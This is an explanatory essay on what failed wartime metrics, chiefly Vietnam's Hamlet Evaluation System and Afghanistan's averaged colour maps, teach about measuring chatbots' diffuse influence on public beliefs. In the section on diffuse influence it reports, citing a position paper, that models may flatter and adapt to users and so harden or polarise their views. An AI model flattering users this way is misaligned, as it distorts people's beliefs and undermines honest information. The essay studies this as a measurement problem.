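# What failed wartime metrics teach about measuring AI's influence on populations

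## What wartime assessors and AI evaluators are trying to measure

People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models (LLMs), about news, law and elections. Governments, researchers and AI companies want to know whether this use is slowly changing what populations believe and how institutions work. Any such effect would be hard to detect because each conversation would contribute little to it. Armies have faced a similar measurement problem. In Vietnam in the 1960s and in Afghanistan after 2001, American commanders needed to know whether the population was shifting its support to the government. They put great effort into finding out, and historians and military analysts have since documented in detail what went wrong.

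### Wars without a front line

*Counterinsurgency* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for American forces, defines an insurgency as organised subversion and violence aimed at taking or contesting political control of a region. Counterinsurgency is the campaign that a government and its allies wage to defeat an insurgency, partly by winning the population's support. They need that support because insurgents live among civilians, and soldiers can seldom find them without civilian help.

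"Hearts and minds" is the usual phrase for what the government is trying to win. The French general Hubert Lyautey used it in Indochina in the 1890s, Sir Gerald Templer made it famous as British high commissioner in Malaya in 1952, and President Lyndon Johnson took it up for Vietnam. Miller (2019), in *To Win the Hearts and Minds*, counts 28 uses by Johnson between January 1964 and August 1968. In one Small Wars Journal contributor's reading, "hearts" means that people think the government's success is in their interest, and "minds" means that they believe its forces can protect them, whether or not they like the soldiers. Some historians go further and argue that Britain's post-war campaigns relied more on coercion than on any kind of persuasion.

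Support is hard to infer from cooperation. A villager who tells a patrol about a buried bomb may favour the government, expect it to win, or fear the patrol. The Joint Chiefs of Staff observe that civilians tend to cooperate with whichever side controls their area, whatever their initial politics.

In a conventional war, commanders can usually tell who is ahead. *Assessing counterinsurgency and stabilization missions*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists the evidence they can use: movement of the front line, losses on each side, factory output and supplies. Commanders in Vietnam had little of this evidence. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of military assessment from the research organisation CNA, describes what the Pentagon did instead under Robert McNamara, a defence secretary who had previously run Ford. From 1966 to 1968 its main measure was the body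 count. Analysts were looking for a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost fighters faster than it could replace them. From 1967, military advisers also graded hamlets every month under the Hamlet Evaluation System.

The same difficulty arose forty years later in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of NATO's force there in 2009, told an audience in London that the war had no "points on a scoreboard" and that Afghans' perceptions would decide it. He still needed an assessment, a judgement on whether the campaign was moving towards its goal. The head of his headquarters' assessment group said, "Our metrics suck." Mushen and Schroden find that politicians and the public ask for assessments most insistently when progress is least obvious, which is also when an honest assessment is hardest to produce.

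### Performance and effectiveness, reliability and validity

Military planners distinguish measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance counts what someone did or delivered, such as patrols, leaflets or miles of road. A measure of effectiveness tracks what changed as a result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of insurgents who hold a district partly by handing out money and work. A building programme there is meant to replace the insurgents as providers, and the number of schools built is very weak evidence of whether it has.

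The number of election questions a chatbot answers in a week and the share it refuses are measures of performance. A measure of effectiveness would show whether the people who asked now know more, have changed their preference or turn out to vote. Counts of output are much easier to collect, so people tend to use them in place of measures of effectiveness. Mushen and Schroden quote a complaint from the Iraq war that the press counted American casualties and the military counted Iraqi soldiers because those numbers were easy to get, and neither count showed who was winning.

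Reliability is how far different observers, or repeated measurements, agree. Validity is how far a measurement captures what people want to know. The body count in Vietnam was unreliable because units disagreed on whom to count, and some included civilians. Even an accurate count would not have been valid, because the number of fighters killed was poor evidence of progress in a contest for the population.

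A clearer example comes from Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Embracing the Fog of War*, a book on wartime metrics by the RAND analyst Ben Connable. The reviewer imagines two hamlets, identical on paper, where roadside bombs become more frequent. In one hamlet the increase is the last effort of a retreating enemy, while in the other it shows that insurgents are settling in. Even if observers agreed exactly on the number of bombs in each hamlet, adding the counts together would produce a meaningless total.

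*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that LLMs' answers have some random variation, so one round of questions is an unreliable measure of a chatbot's politics. An evaluator can mostly fix this by asking many times and averaging the answers. An average that stays the same every week is a reliable measure of the model's answers, but no amount of repetition makes it a valid measure of users' beliefs, since users may ask different questions, skim the reply or disagree with it.

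### Diffuse AI influence

Diffuse AI influence means small, slow and widespread effects of AI use on beliefs, habits and institutions, with no single incident to point to. Two related problems get more attention and are easier to investigate.

One kind of harm is the deliberate influence campaign. In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice, urging them to skip the primary and save their vote for November. Investigators can establish what the message said and when it was sent, and can at least try to list the people who heard it. The other kind is harm to one user, such as fraud, harassment or a loss of privacy. Each case has a victim, and a company or a court can deal with it.

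*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the New Hampshire calls to introduce a class of risk that has neither feature. Its clearest example involves a government agency. If people use AI to send the agency a million coherent, rule-abiding comments on a proposed regulation, it can no longer read everything it receives, even though no individual comment is objectionable.

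The position paper describes two mechanisms that could push beliefs in opposite directions. Where many people rely on a few similarly trained models, opinion may converge on the models' default framing. Where models flatter their users and adapt to them, each person's existing views may harden and the population may polarise. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to predict which will dominate, and as a position paper it makes the mechanisms plausible without establishing their size. The possibility of opposite effects still matters for measurement, because a country's average opinion could stay flat in either case. If both processes were at work in different groups, even the spread of opinion might look unchanged.

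Influence can also be good. Experiments have found that LLMs can persuade people on policy questions, but Metaxa and Engler also cite an experiment in which using an LLM increased people's political knowledge as much as using Google Search did. An evaluator who looks only for harm will miss part of an LLM's influence.

### How many people AI reaches

Weekly use of generative AI tools across six countries rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Use for news and politics is harder to measure. The widest survey is the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, for which the polling firm YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Metaxa and Engler collect several national polls.

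| Population | What counts as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| International sample, 2026 | AI chatbots for news, weekly | 10% (7% in 2025) | Reuters Institute |
| International sample, 2026 | AI as the main source of news | 1% | Reuters Institute |
| Americans, March 2026 | AI for news, at least occasionally | 46% | Metaxa and Engler |
| Americans, March 2026 | AI to understand politics, at least rarely | 39% | Metaxa and Engler |
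| US voters, February 2026 | Very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections | 39% | Metaxa and Engler |
| Eligible UK voters, week before the 2024 election | LLM chatbots for election information | 13% | Metaxa and Engler |

These numbers are compatible, though people who saw only the 1% or only the 46% would form very different ideas of how much there is to worry about. The surveys cover different populations and use different thresholds ("weekly" is much stricter than "at least rarely"), and the February poll asks about intentions. All of them also rely on self-reports. The Reuters Institute cautions, about its questions on clicking through to news sites, that people misremember what they do and give answers they think will look good.

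The survey questions miss some exposure to AI. By March 2026 Google had introduced AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, in every market in the survey except France. Google does not show them for some breaking news, but someone who reads one while looking up the background to a story may well believe, and tell a pollster, that they never use AI for news.

### What the two problems share

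Wartime assessors have no village whose true level of support for the government is known in advance, so they cannot check their measures the way an engineer checks a thermometer against boiling water. McChrystal told an audience in London that the answer to who was winning depended on whom one asked. AI evaluators also lack a known value to check against, because they cannot observe what a population would have believed without chatbots and do not agree on what a neutral chatbot would say. Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness" and OpenAI for "objectivity", while Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to be truthful pushed their answers to the left.

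The changes being measured are also slow, and a five-year trend is difficult to follow with methods that last a year or two. NATO's headquarters in Afghanistan overhauled its assessments under McChrystal in 2009, again under David Petraeus in 2010 and again after John Allen took over in 2011, as Mushen and Schroden recount. AI systems also change while they are being studied. Companies adjust their models and the standing instructions behind them, sometimes without announcing it, and nobody can go back to ask last year's chatbot what it would have told a voter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to record a baseline when a campaign begins, but it is too late to do that for chatbots.

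Other causes can also produce the changes that assessors and evaluators measure. According to military doctrine, staffs struggle to isolate the effect of any one action, and conditions often shift for reasons unconnected with the troops. A district might calm down because of a new governor or a good harvest. Similarly, chatbots arrived in a news environment that was already changing. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found that social media and video networks had overtaken both television and news organisations' own sites as the most common route to news, and that trust in news had fallen to its lowest level since 2015. Anyone who detects a shift in public opinion this year has to rule out these other causes before attributing it to chatbots.

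The nine in ten people who do not use a chatbot for news in a given week are a poor comparison group for those who do. Use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and it is higher among keen followers of the news and at both political extremes (16% on the far left, 15% on the far right). The two groups therefore differed before anyone used a chatbot. Non-users also read AI summaries in search results, and they talk to people who use chatbots, which is an example of spillover, an effect that reaches people who were not themselves exposed. Wartime analysts also had trouble finding untouched places. In Bosnia in the 1990s, NATO's analysts used one town that the violence had largely spared as their standard of "normal". France might serve as a rough equivalent of that town for AI Overviews, although French users do have ChatGPT.

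Finally, the people who produce the evidence have a stake in the results. Units in Vietnam inflated their body counts to please headquarters, and Mushen and Schroden report that some recent commanders chose metrics to fit the message they wanted to send. AI companies hold most of the data on how people use their products, and releasing it invites criticism. Independent researchers also have a stake, though a smaller one. Metaxa and Engler run a monitoring system, AI Watchman, and a finding that AI's influence was negligible would do little to justify such projects.

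### Where the comparison is weak

Metaxa and Engler use social media as their precedent for AI, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare AI with traditional media. Comparing AI with counterinsurgency is an argument by analogy, so the wartime record can suggest which mistakes to look for but is not evidence that AI evaluators are making them.

A villager asked about the government during a war may be speaking to someone with a gun, or may expect a visit from the insurgents that night, and so has good reason to hide an opinion. Most chatbot users face no such threat, so their survey answers should be more candid. But those answers may still miss changes in belief, because a person whose views have drifted over two years of ordinary use may not have noticed. Armies could also look for physical signs of territorial control, such as which side could move along a road after dark, while belief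 change from AI has no obvious physical sign.

The army also had a declared goal, so a commander could at least say that more support for the government was better. AI companies state aims for what their models say, but these are not targets for what the public should think, and most people would be alarmed if the companies had such targets. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff admit that counterinsurgency campaigns rarely have well-defined end states and that many objectives emerge along the way.

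AI evaluators' biggest advantage over wartime assessors is chatbot logs. Companies can hold the text of what users asked and what the model answered, which is far more detail than an adviser in a hamlet could collect. But outsiders mostly cannot see the logs, and having plenty of data did not solve the assessors' problems in Iraq. From late 2006 the military there pulled its reports into a single database, which filled up with duplicates and errors, and Mushen and Schroden describe analysts with endless data and no framework for using it. Chatbot logs should be much cleaner, but they are still records of performance, because they stop when the user closes the window, before that person argues with a neighbour or casts a vote.

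## Ratings by officials in the field: the Hamlet Evaluation System

In October 1966 Robert McNamara asked the CIA for a better way to follow the war in the South Vietnamese countryside. American advisers there already wrote long reports on their provinces and districts, but few commanders read them and nobody could combine them into totals. The military also produced a monthly estimate of how many people each side controlled. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) describes that estimate as so inaccurate that villages could move on paper from the government to the Viet Cong, the southern communist insurgents, because of "administrative reevaluations."

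A CIA officer and two programmers designed the replacement, the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), in two weeks to meet McNamara's deadline of 1 January 1967. It ran until 1973. The army commissioned an outside check of the ratings within the first year, so the evidence on how trustworthy they were is unusually good.

### How an adviser graded a hamlet

A hamlet was a small settlement, and several made up a village. South Vietnam had between 11,000 and 13,000 hamlets, depending on the count. Each of its roughly 235 districts had an American adviser, normally an army officer on a twelve-month tour, who worked alongside the Vietnamese district chief. Every month the adviser graded each hamlet in his district, 37 on average.

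The adviser used a standard worksheet with six headings. Three concerned security: Viet Cong military activity, Viet Cong political activity, and the strength of the government's own forces. The other three concerned development: local administration, health and education, and the economy. Each heading had three indicators, and the adviser graded all 18 from E (worst) to A (best).

The guidelines defined each letter grade. For education, a hamlet earned an E if the government provided no schooling and a D if it provided only part-time activities. A C required a proper primary school, though a quarter or more of the children might not be enrolled. For a B, at least 90% had to be enrolled. For an A, at least 90% had to attend, and the hamlet also needed adult literacy classes and access to secondary or vocational education. Some advisers said that parts of the United States would struggle to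 get an A for development.

The back of the sheet listed problem areas such as misconduct by friendly troops, corruption, taxes, refugees and drinking water. The adviser also recorded how confident he was in his ratings, although most advisers thought this part of the form had little or no value.

Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population*, a study of HES as an early geographical information system, describes what happened to the worksheet next. The district adviser sent it to the provincial adviser, who reviewed it and forwarded it to the American headquarters in Saigon. Staff there punched the data onto cards, one per hamlet, and fed more than 11,000 cards a month through a Univac machine that often broke down. The system averaged the 18 grades into one overall grade for the hamlet. Hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled received a V and no detailed rating. Provincial advisers and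 commanders got back statistical tables and maps that marked each hamlet with a single letter.

### From judgement to factual questions

The ratings depended a great deal on how each adviser read the instructions. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reports interviews with 40 district advisers, 28 of whom had difficulty translating what they saw into the worksheet's terms. Some gave hamlets an E for medical care because no mobile medical team had visited, even though people could easily reach a good government clinic five kilometres away. The full guidelines allowed a higher grade in that case, but these advisers had relied on the shorter wording of the worksheet. Others did not know whether an "accessible" school had to be inside the hamlet. The form also gave no credit for Catholic or other private schools, which were common.

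In 1969 the headquarters introduced a revised version, HES-70, in which advisers answered factual questions instead of assigning grades. A scoring algorithm in Saigon then turned their answers into grades. According to *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan* (Bithorn, 2014), the questions included whether residents who were prime Viet Cong targets slept in their own homes at night, whether the hamlet had a government-appointed chief, and whether it had a market. A further revision in 1971 added questions and changed how the system calculated its indices.

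This change was sensible because two advisers are more likely to agree on whether a hamlet has a market than on whether its economy deserves a B. Somebody still had to decide how much a market should count, but the algorithm applied that judgement to every hamlet in the same way. The adviser still had to find out where people slept, often by asking a Vietnamese official. The reliability figures below are all for the original version, so they cannot show how much the revision helped.

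### The 1968 reliability study

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool directed the outside check for the Simulmatics Corporation, a private contractor. His team said explicitly that it was testing reliability, not validity. It had no true value to check against, so it could only test whether other observers agreed with the adviser on how far the government had brought a hamlet under its control, a process usually called "pacification".

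From August 1967, teams of American officers and civilian analysts visited forty districts, about 18% of the districts that had advisers. They chose the districts to cover a range of terrain and security conditions, not to represent the country as a whole. They usually stayed overnight and promised the advisers anonymity. In 28 of the districts, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 residents and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The teams and the students coordinated only in Saigon, and residents had no sign that the two groups belonged to the same study.

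The students asked residents where people went when they were ill, whether it was safe to walk to the market in the evening, and who the hamlet chief was. Analysts then used the answers from each interview to grade the hamlet on the HES criteria. Residents' answers covered only 16 of the worksheet's 35 topics, and officials' answers covered 23. The analysts also made a third set of ratings by weighing the two kinds of interview against each other.

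About four in five of the 106 hamlets had an HES grade of B or C. None had an E or a V, because those places were too dangerous for interviewers. The study therefore provides no evidence about the hamlets where the government was weakest, where an adviser would also have found it hardest to learn anything.

Pool and colleagues calculated the correlation between each set of ratings and HES. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

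| Ratings compared with HES | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| From interviews with residents | .07 | not calculated | not calculated |
| From interviews with hamlet chiefs | .35 | .53 | .30 |
| Analysts' own judgement | .23 | .53 | .14 |

The advisers agreed moderately well with the chiefs and the analysts about security, but much less about development. Their overall grades had almost no relationship to what residents described. Only the security results were individually statistically significant, though Pool and colleagues point out that agreement was better than chance in every comparison.

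They also counted how often two ratings fell within one letter grade of each other. Advisers' and residents' ratings did so 68.9% of the time. Because most hamlets were in the middle of the scale, grades assigned at random in the same proportions would have come that close 66.8% of the time. The team calculated the chance figure for this reason, and any report of agreement between raters should include one.

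The results for individual items are more revealing than the totals.

| Worksheet item | Residents | Hamlet chiefs | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong military incidents | .38 | .51 | .54 |
| Percentage of refugees | .16 | .53 | .43 |
| Education | .27 | .30 | .39 |
| Government response to popular aspirations | .05 | .27 | .12 |
| Government information and propaganda work | −.03 | .24 | .05 |
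| Condition of main routes | .05 | .08 | −.03 |
| Misconduct by friendly forces | −.06 | −.07 | −.02 |

An attack on a hamlet is hard to miss. Pool and colleagues give a similar explanation for the fairly good results on education and refugees, which is that an adviser could count classrooms and people. Agreement was lower on whether the government was giving people what they wanted, and there was none on misconduct by friendly forces, which villagers had an obvious reason not to raise with an American officer.

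The routes are an exception, because a road is about as visible as anything on the list. The trouble seems to have been the definition. Several advisers in the Mekong Delta thought the item ignored canals, although the form mentioned them, and others could not decide whether a footpath that suited the residents was "in good repair". So raters need to agree on what they are looking for, even when it is easy to see.

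### Why noise lowers a correlation

Reading the .53 correlation as "about half right" would be unfair to the advisers, because Pool and colleagues warn that their comparison ratings were also unreliable. Those ratings relied on analysts' interpretations of a handful of interviews, which give only a rough picture of a hamlet. Random errors in two measures are unrelated, so the measures correlate less with each other than either does with the truth.

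If the advisers' ratings correlate at *a* with the real state of the hamlets, the comparison ratings correlate at *b*, and their errors are unrelated, the expected correlation between the two sets of ratings is *a* × *b*. Two quite good measures, at .8 and .7, would correlate with each other at only .56. The security result of .53 could come from two measures that each correlate at about .73 with the truth, which would be good enough for many purposes.

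The same reasoning explains the other results less well. If both measures of development were equally good, a correlation of .14 would put each at about .37. The correlation of .07 for residents' overall ratings is so low that noise can explain it only if at least one of the measures was very poor. If the advisers' overall ratings were as good as .73, the ratings from residents' interviews would have to be about .10. That is possible, given how few topics the residents could cover, but it would mean that the study had hardly tested the advisers against residents.

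The absence of E and V hamlets probably lowered the correlations further, since raters agree more easily on the order of very different places than of similar ones. Errors that two raters share, however, raise a correlation. Three-quarters of the advisers named the district chief as a source for their ratings, and 45% named village and hamlet chiefs. Some of the advisers' agreement with hamlet chiefs may therefore have come from writing down what chiefs had told them. Pool and colleagues' data cannot distinguish this from agreement between people who independently noticed the same thing.

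### Which advisers agreed, and which were optimistic

The adviser's average rating was within one grade of the analysts' in 20 of the 28 districts where a comparison was possible. It was more than a grade higher in seven districts and more than a grade lower in one.

| Adviser's situation | Districts within one grade of the analysts |
|---|---|
| Had language training | 14 of 16 |
| No language training | 6 of 12 |
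| Rated fewer than 40 hamlets | 9 of 10 |
| Rated 40 to 79 hamlets | 9 of 13 |
| Rated 80 or more hamlets | 2 of 5 |
| Civilian adviser also present | 9 of 9 |
| No civilian adviser | 11 of 19 |

These numbers are small, and Pool and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons seldom reached statistical significance. They also could not hold one factor constant while examining another. Still, the differences run in the expected direction, since an adviser who spoke some Vietnamese could hear from more people and one with eighty hamlets could not visit them all. Belcher describes advisers as visiting every hamlet every month, but only 16 of the 39 in the 1968 sample visited even 80% of theirs.

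The advisers were more optimistic than the other sources about development, but no more optimistic about security, and perhaps slightly less. Pool and colleagues were reluctant to call the optimism a mistake, because the advisers who drew on the widest range of sources were, if anything, more optimistic than the rest and may have known things the interviewers missed.

They also argued that optimism did not affect trends, since a constant error disappears when one month's score is subtracted from the next. This holds only if the error stays constant, and their own figures give some reason to doubt that it did. One of 11 advisers in their first three months in the district rated more than a grade above the analysts, compared with six of 17 who had been there longer.

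Changes to the system could also look like changes in the hamlets. After headquarters revised HES in May 1967, between 68% and 91% of advisers, depending on the region, altered some ratings in June. In later months the figure was between 17% and 55% in most regions. Pool and colleagues proposed letting advisers put an asterisk beside any rating they changed because they now understood the hamlet better, so that analysts in Saigon could tell a revised opinion from a real change in the hamlet.

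The army had also asked whether advisers inflated their ratings to help their careers. Pool and colleagues found no evidence that they did. The provincial officers who wrote the advisers' performance reports denied using HES scores, and only one adviser in forty said that his superior's likely reaction affected his ratings. Two said that a Vietnamese district chief had tried unsuccessfully to get them to change a grade. People might deny inflating ratings or feeling pressure to do so in an interview, but the monthly records also showed no steady rise in ratings.

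However, advisers changed fewer ratings as their tours went on, and the team could not rule out that "downward movement is going unreported". If an adviser leaves a B in place while a hamlet deteriorates, the records show no grade inflation. Pool and colleagues urged the army never to judge advisers by their HES scores, to reward candour and accuracy instead, and to let advisers lower a rating without justifying it.

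Daddis is less reassuring about the pressure to show progress. He cites advisers who faced hostile questioning after downgrading hamlets, and one officer who remembered "a bit of grade creep". The two accounts can be reconciled. In 1967 only four of the 18 provinces that Pool and colleagues visited put definite emphasis on the report, so advisers had less reason to worry about it. And an adviser who wants to avoid an unpleasant meeting will keep quiet about a decline, the kind of distortion the 1968 study was least able to detect.

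### Did HES fail?

Pool and colleagues concluded that HES was "basically sound" from the national level down to the district, and that its security trends were reasonably reliable. They did not think it was good enough to judge a single hamlet on a single indicator. It is reasonable to trust the aggregates more, because random errors tend to cancel when analysts average many hamlets. But averaging would not have removed the optimism on development, because hamlets shared that error.

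Others were much harsher. In December 1968 Congressman John Tunney reported that HES could not give an accurate picture. He argued that advisers left after a year, that their replacements had little training, and that residents were afraid to talk about security to a foreign soldier in uniform. He called the system "garbage in, garbage out". Critics also pointed out that HES had given no warning of the Tet Offensive, the wave of communist attacks that began in January 1968. That seems a harsh test, since HES described conditions in hamlets and the offensive mainly hit towns and cities.

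A journalist raised a more serious objection at a press conference in December 1967. HES showed 500,000 more people living in secure areas than a year earlier, and the journalist pointed out that about the same number had moved into refugee camps. Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification programme, agreed that people who came into secured areas improved the figures. So a correct number could be badly misinterpreted, because bombing a family out of its home might register as progress. Checking whether raters agreed with each other would not have exposed this problem. George Allen, the CIA officer on the design team, later said he thought military operations, particularly bombing, had wiped out about 2,000 hamlets during the war.

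Daddis's central criticism is that HES did not measure what mattered most. Komer described pacification as a process of converting people to the government's side, but the worksheet mostly recorded programmes and activities. Some advisers had also complained to Pool and colleagues that the form had no place to record popular loyalty. Komer later conceded that the data allowed only "indirect inferences" about what people in the countryside thought.

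HES also has defenders. Thomas Thayer, a Pentagon analyst during the war, concluded that it was effective overall and that independent reporting systems confirmed its results. In a postwar survey of American generals, three-quarters said that HES had weaknesses but was about as good as anyone could devise. The generals were not neutral, but they were right that nobody had produced an obviously better system at the time.

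Bithorn, a US Army major who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, wants a similar system in place from the first day of any future campaign. NATO's headquarters in Kabul publicised a fall in insurgent attacks, but he argues that attacks fell partly because insurgents avoided fights they would lose. The headquarters had no system for tracking the campaign's effect on the population. HES at least recorded every month who governed the same set of places, and Bithorn thinks it came closer to a solution than anything the Americans used in Afghanistan.

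This is a good argument for regular local reporting, but a weaker one for using HES to measure popular support. Bithorn wants commanders to know when popular support falls below the minimum needed for success, but HES did not measure support. He also cites strong correlations between a hamlet's security score and the Viet Cong's ability to tax and recruit there. These correlations may be partly circular, since the grade definitions he lists include whether the Viet Cong were collecting taxes.

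Scholars have found the data useful for a narrower purpose. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* uses HES to examine how violence against civilians varied with territorial control. Insurgents killed selectively, mainly where they had predominant but incomplete control. Government and American forces used indiscriminate violence mainly in the areas insurgents dominated most. Violence of both kinds was lower in the most contested areas, so a quiet hamlet was not necessarily safe for the government. The study uses HES to identify who controlled a place, a measure close to the security ratings that did best in 1968.

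Much of the dispute is therefore about what HES was for. It was probably worth having as a rough map of control. Its development scores were considerably weaker, and its grades did not measure loyalty, because the worksheet had no questions about it.

### Checking AI raters against users

Like the district adviser, an expert who grades chatbot conversations for political influence describes people from the outside, and so does an AI model that grades conversations in bulk. The obvious check is to question the users from a sample of the rated conversations, in enough detail to compare their answers with the ratings item by item.

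A second rater is a poor substitute for that check. Two AI models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, much as an adviser and a hamlet chief could agree because one had informed the other.

Evaluators should also expect the pattern in the 1968 item results to recur. Raters may agree almost perfectly on whether an answer mentioned a candidate or cited a source, because anyone can see that in the text. That agreement gives no reason to believe their ratings of whether the user came away trusting the candidate less. If evaluators combine both kinds of item into a single reliability figure, the easy items will make the hard ones look more reliable than they are.

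The sample of users needs as much care as the ratings. The 1968 interviewers could not reach the hamlets where the government was weakest. Similarly, people who distrust AI companies or researchers may refuse to take part, and a rater who judges volunteers accurately could still be wrong about those who refuse.

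## Combining many measures into one score

Commanders in Afghanistan had more measures than they had time to read. Their staffs turned the measures into numbers, averaged them and showed the averages as colours on a map. Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the US Naval War College, spent six weeks of 2010 advising a Marine headquarters on its assessments. In *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken* (2011), he calls much of what he saw "junk arithmetic".

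### From coded answers to a coloured map

NATO ran the war through regional commands, each responsible for part of a country with about 400 districts. For a time, the southern command used the Regional Operational Design Effects Assessment. Assessors answered questions about local conditions and coded each answer from one to five, and the staff averaged the codes. Senior commanders usually saw the conclusions as a map that showed each district in one of five colours, or in white if nobody had assessed it.

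Schroden (2011), in *Why Operations Assessments Fail*, traces this approach to a US Army planning manual whose sample framework took weighted averages of measures in different units. An average of attacks per week and kilometres of paved road, for example, doesn't measure anything, and Schroden thought the weights were probably arbitrary. The framework also assumed that each action had a separate effect, although a new road may be of little use to a village without a police post to protect it. Officers with no training in assessment copied the framework from one another, and Schroden kept seeing the same red, yellow and green charts at conferences.

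### Averaging an ordinal scale

Codes from one to five form an ordinal scale. A four is better than a three, but nobody has established that the step from three to four is as large as the step from one to two. Downes-Martin compares the codes to officers' pay grades, which run from O-1 for a second lieutenant to O-10 for a four-star general. Adding the grades of a major (O-4) and a captain (O-3) gives seven, but the two officers together are not equivalent to a brigadier general (O-7). Averaging has the same problem, since a second lieutenant and a brigadier general have an average grade of O-4, the same as two majors.

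The choice of numbers can decide which district looks better. Suppose a staff asks two questions about each of two districts, with answers numbered 1 to 5. District A gets a 3 on both and averages 3. District B gets a 1 and a 4 and averages 2.5, so A appears to be ahead. But an ordinal scale can use any numbers that keep the answers in order. If the staff had labelled the top two answers 8 and 9 instead of 4 and 5, B would average 4.5 and overtake A, even though neither district had changed.

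Downes-Martin regards every average of ranks as meaningless, which is slightly too strict. If A had at least as many answers as B at two or above, at three or above, and so on up the scale, A's average would never be lower than B's under any numbering that kept the order. When each is ahead at some levels, as here, the ranking depends on the numbering. A staff can test for this by trying several numberings, or avoid the problem by reporting how many answers fell into each category. The Hamlet Evaluation System had the same weakness, because it averaged 18 letter grades into one.

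### Averaging colours and adding up districts

Regional commands gave security, governance and development each a colour, then chose an overall colour. The overall colour turned out to be the average position of the other three on the colour bar. Downes-Martin called this "color averaging" and watched briefers struggle to explain their choice of overall colour in operational terms.

In such an average, a gain in one area makes up for an equal loss in another. If attacks stop in a district while its officials become more corrupt, the overall colour may stay the same. Downes-Martin thought the important question was whether the Afghan government could hold the district once foreign troops handed it over. If that required both decent security and decent governance, the worse of the two ratings would be a better guide than their average. The staffs had no theory of how governments lose districts,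 so they had no basis for choosing between the two methods.

Totals caused similar problems by hiding differences among the things counted. One assessment described the Afghan National Police as "nearly 100 percent filled", although the force had too many patrolmen and far too few officers and sergeants. In another case, an officer told several generals that an area had seven schools. Another source had counted three, and the other four turned out to be tents.

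Staffs also had no tested method for combining districts into a regional score. A plain average gives a nearly empty district as much weight as a provincial capital. Weighting by population would correct that but still ignore connections between districts, such as a road insurgents use to supply one district from another. Staffs couldn't work out the right formula from experience either, because the war was still going on and no district had a final outcome. Downes-Martin compares them to Robert Norton, a seventeenth-century gunner who could measure his powder, his shot and the angle of his gun but lived before Newton's theory of gravity. Gunners then predicted where a shot would land more accurately by judgement than by the published formulas.

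The political harm these summaries did is harder to establish. *The Subprime Strategy Crisis* (Livieratos, 2021), published a month after Kabul fell, compares them to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Banks had repackaged good and bad loans so often that buyers knew only the overall rating. The comparison plausibly explains how weak measures escaped notice in Washington, though Livieratos, a US Army strategist, mainly blames the belief that tactical successes add up to strategic progress.

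### A divided population with a neutral score

The commands took their five-colour scale from a model that divided the population into five groups, ranging from active supporters of the government to active supporters of the insurgency. The model spread people across all five groups. Staffs instead treated the groups as points on a scale and placed a whole district at one point, a problem that better numbering would not have fixed.

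Suppose strong opponents of the government score 1 and strong supporters score 5. A district split evenly between them averages (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 5) = 3, which is also the score of a district where everyone is neutral.

| District | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Scores 3 | Scores 4 | Scores 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 0 |
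| Evenly spread | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3 | 1.4 |
| Polarised | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 3 | 2 |

One staff proposed rating a polarised population as "on the fence" but could not say how it would rate one spread evenly across the scale. Some commands coloured two neighbouring boxes instead of one, but this still could not show a population split between opposite ends.

The standard deviation, a measure of spread, and the percentages both distinguish the three districts, but only the standard deviation assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. A commander would presumably want to know how the districts differ, because winning over people who have no strong view is a different task from keeping two hostile camps apart.

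### When a change is larger than the error

Many of the numbers came from polls. Downes-Martin puts the polls' claimed margins of error at about 3 percentage points for the whole country, 5 for a region and 10 for a district. Staffs often ignored these margins and announced trends based on small changes.

Suppose 40% of a district's residents say in spring that they trust the police, and 52% say so in autumn. Each poll has a margin of error of 10 points. Because the polls' errors are independent, the margin for the difference is the square root of 10² + 10², or about 14 points. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 26.

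Downes-Martin's rule of thumb is to require a change of about double the margin, or 20 points for a district. This assumes that both polls are wrong by the full margin and in opposite directions, which is unlikely. If the margins are the usual 95% ones, a threshold of 14 points gives a false alarm in 5% of districts where nothing has changed, and a threshold of 20 points does so in about 0.6%. The stricter rule makes more sense for a staff scanning 400 districts, because if nothing had changed anywhere, the lower threshold would produce about 20 false trends and the higher one about two. Downes-Martin also suspected that the true errors were larger than claimed, because the margins didn't account for fraud or intimidation.

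The same calculation applies to polls today. Ipsos' *Public Attitudes on Digital Governance* (2025), an international online survey, gives margins of 3.8 points for samples of 1,000 people and 5.4 points for samples of 500.

| Poll | Margin for one poll | Margin for a change between two | Double the single margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, national | 3 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Afghanistan, region | 5 | 7.1 | 10 |
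| Afghanistan, district | 10 | 14.1 | 20 |
| Ipsos, 1,000 people | 3.8 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| Ipsos, 500 people | 5.4 | 7.6 | 10.8 |

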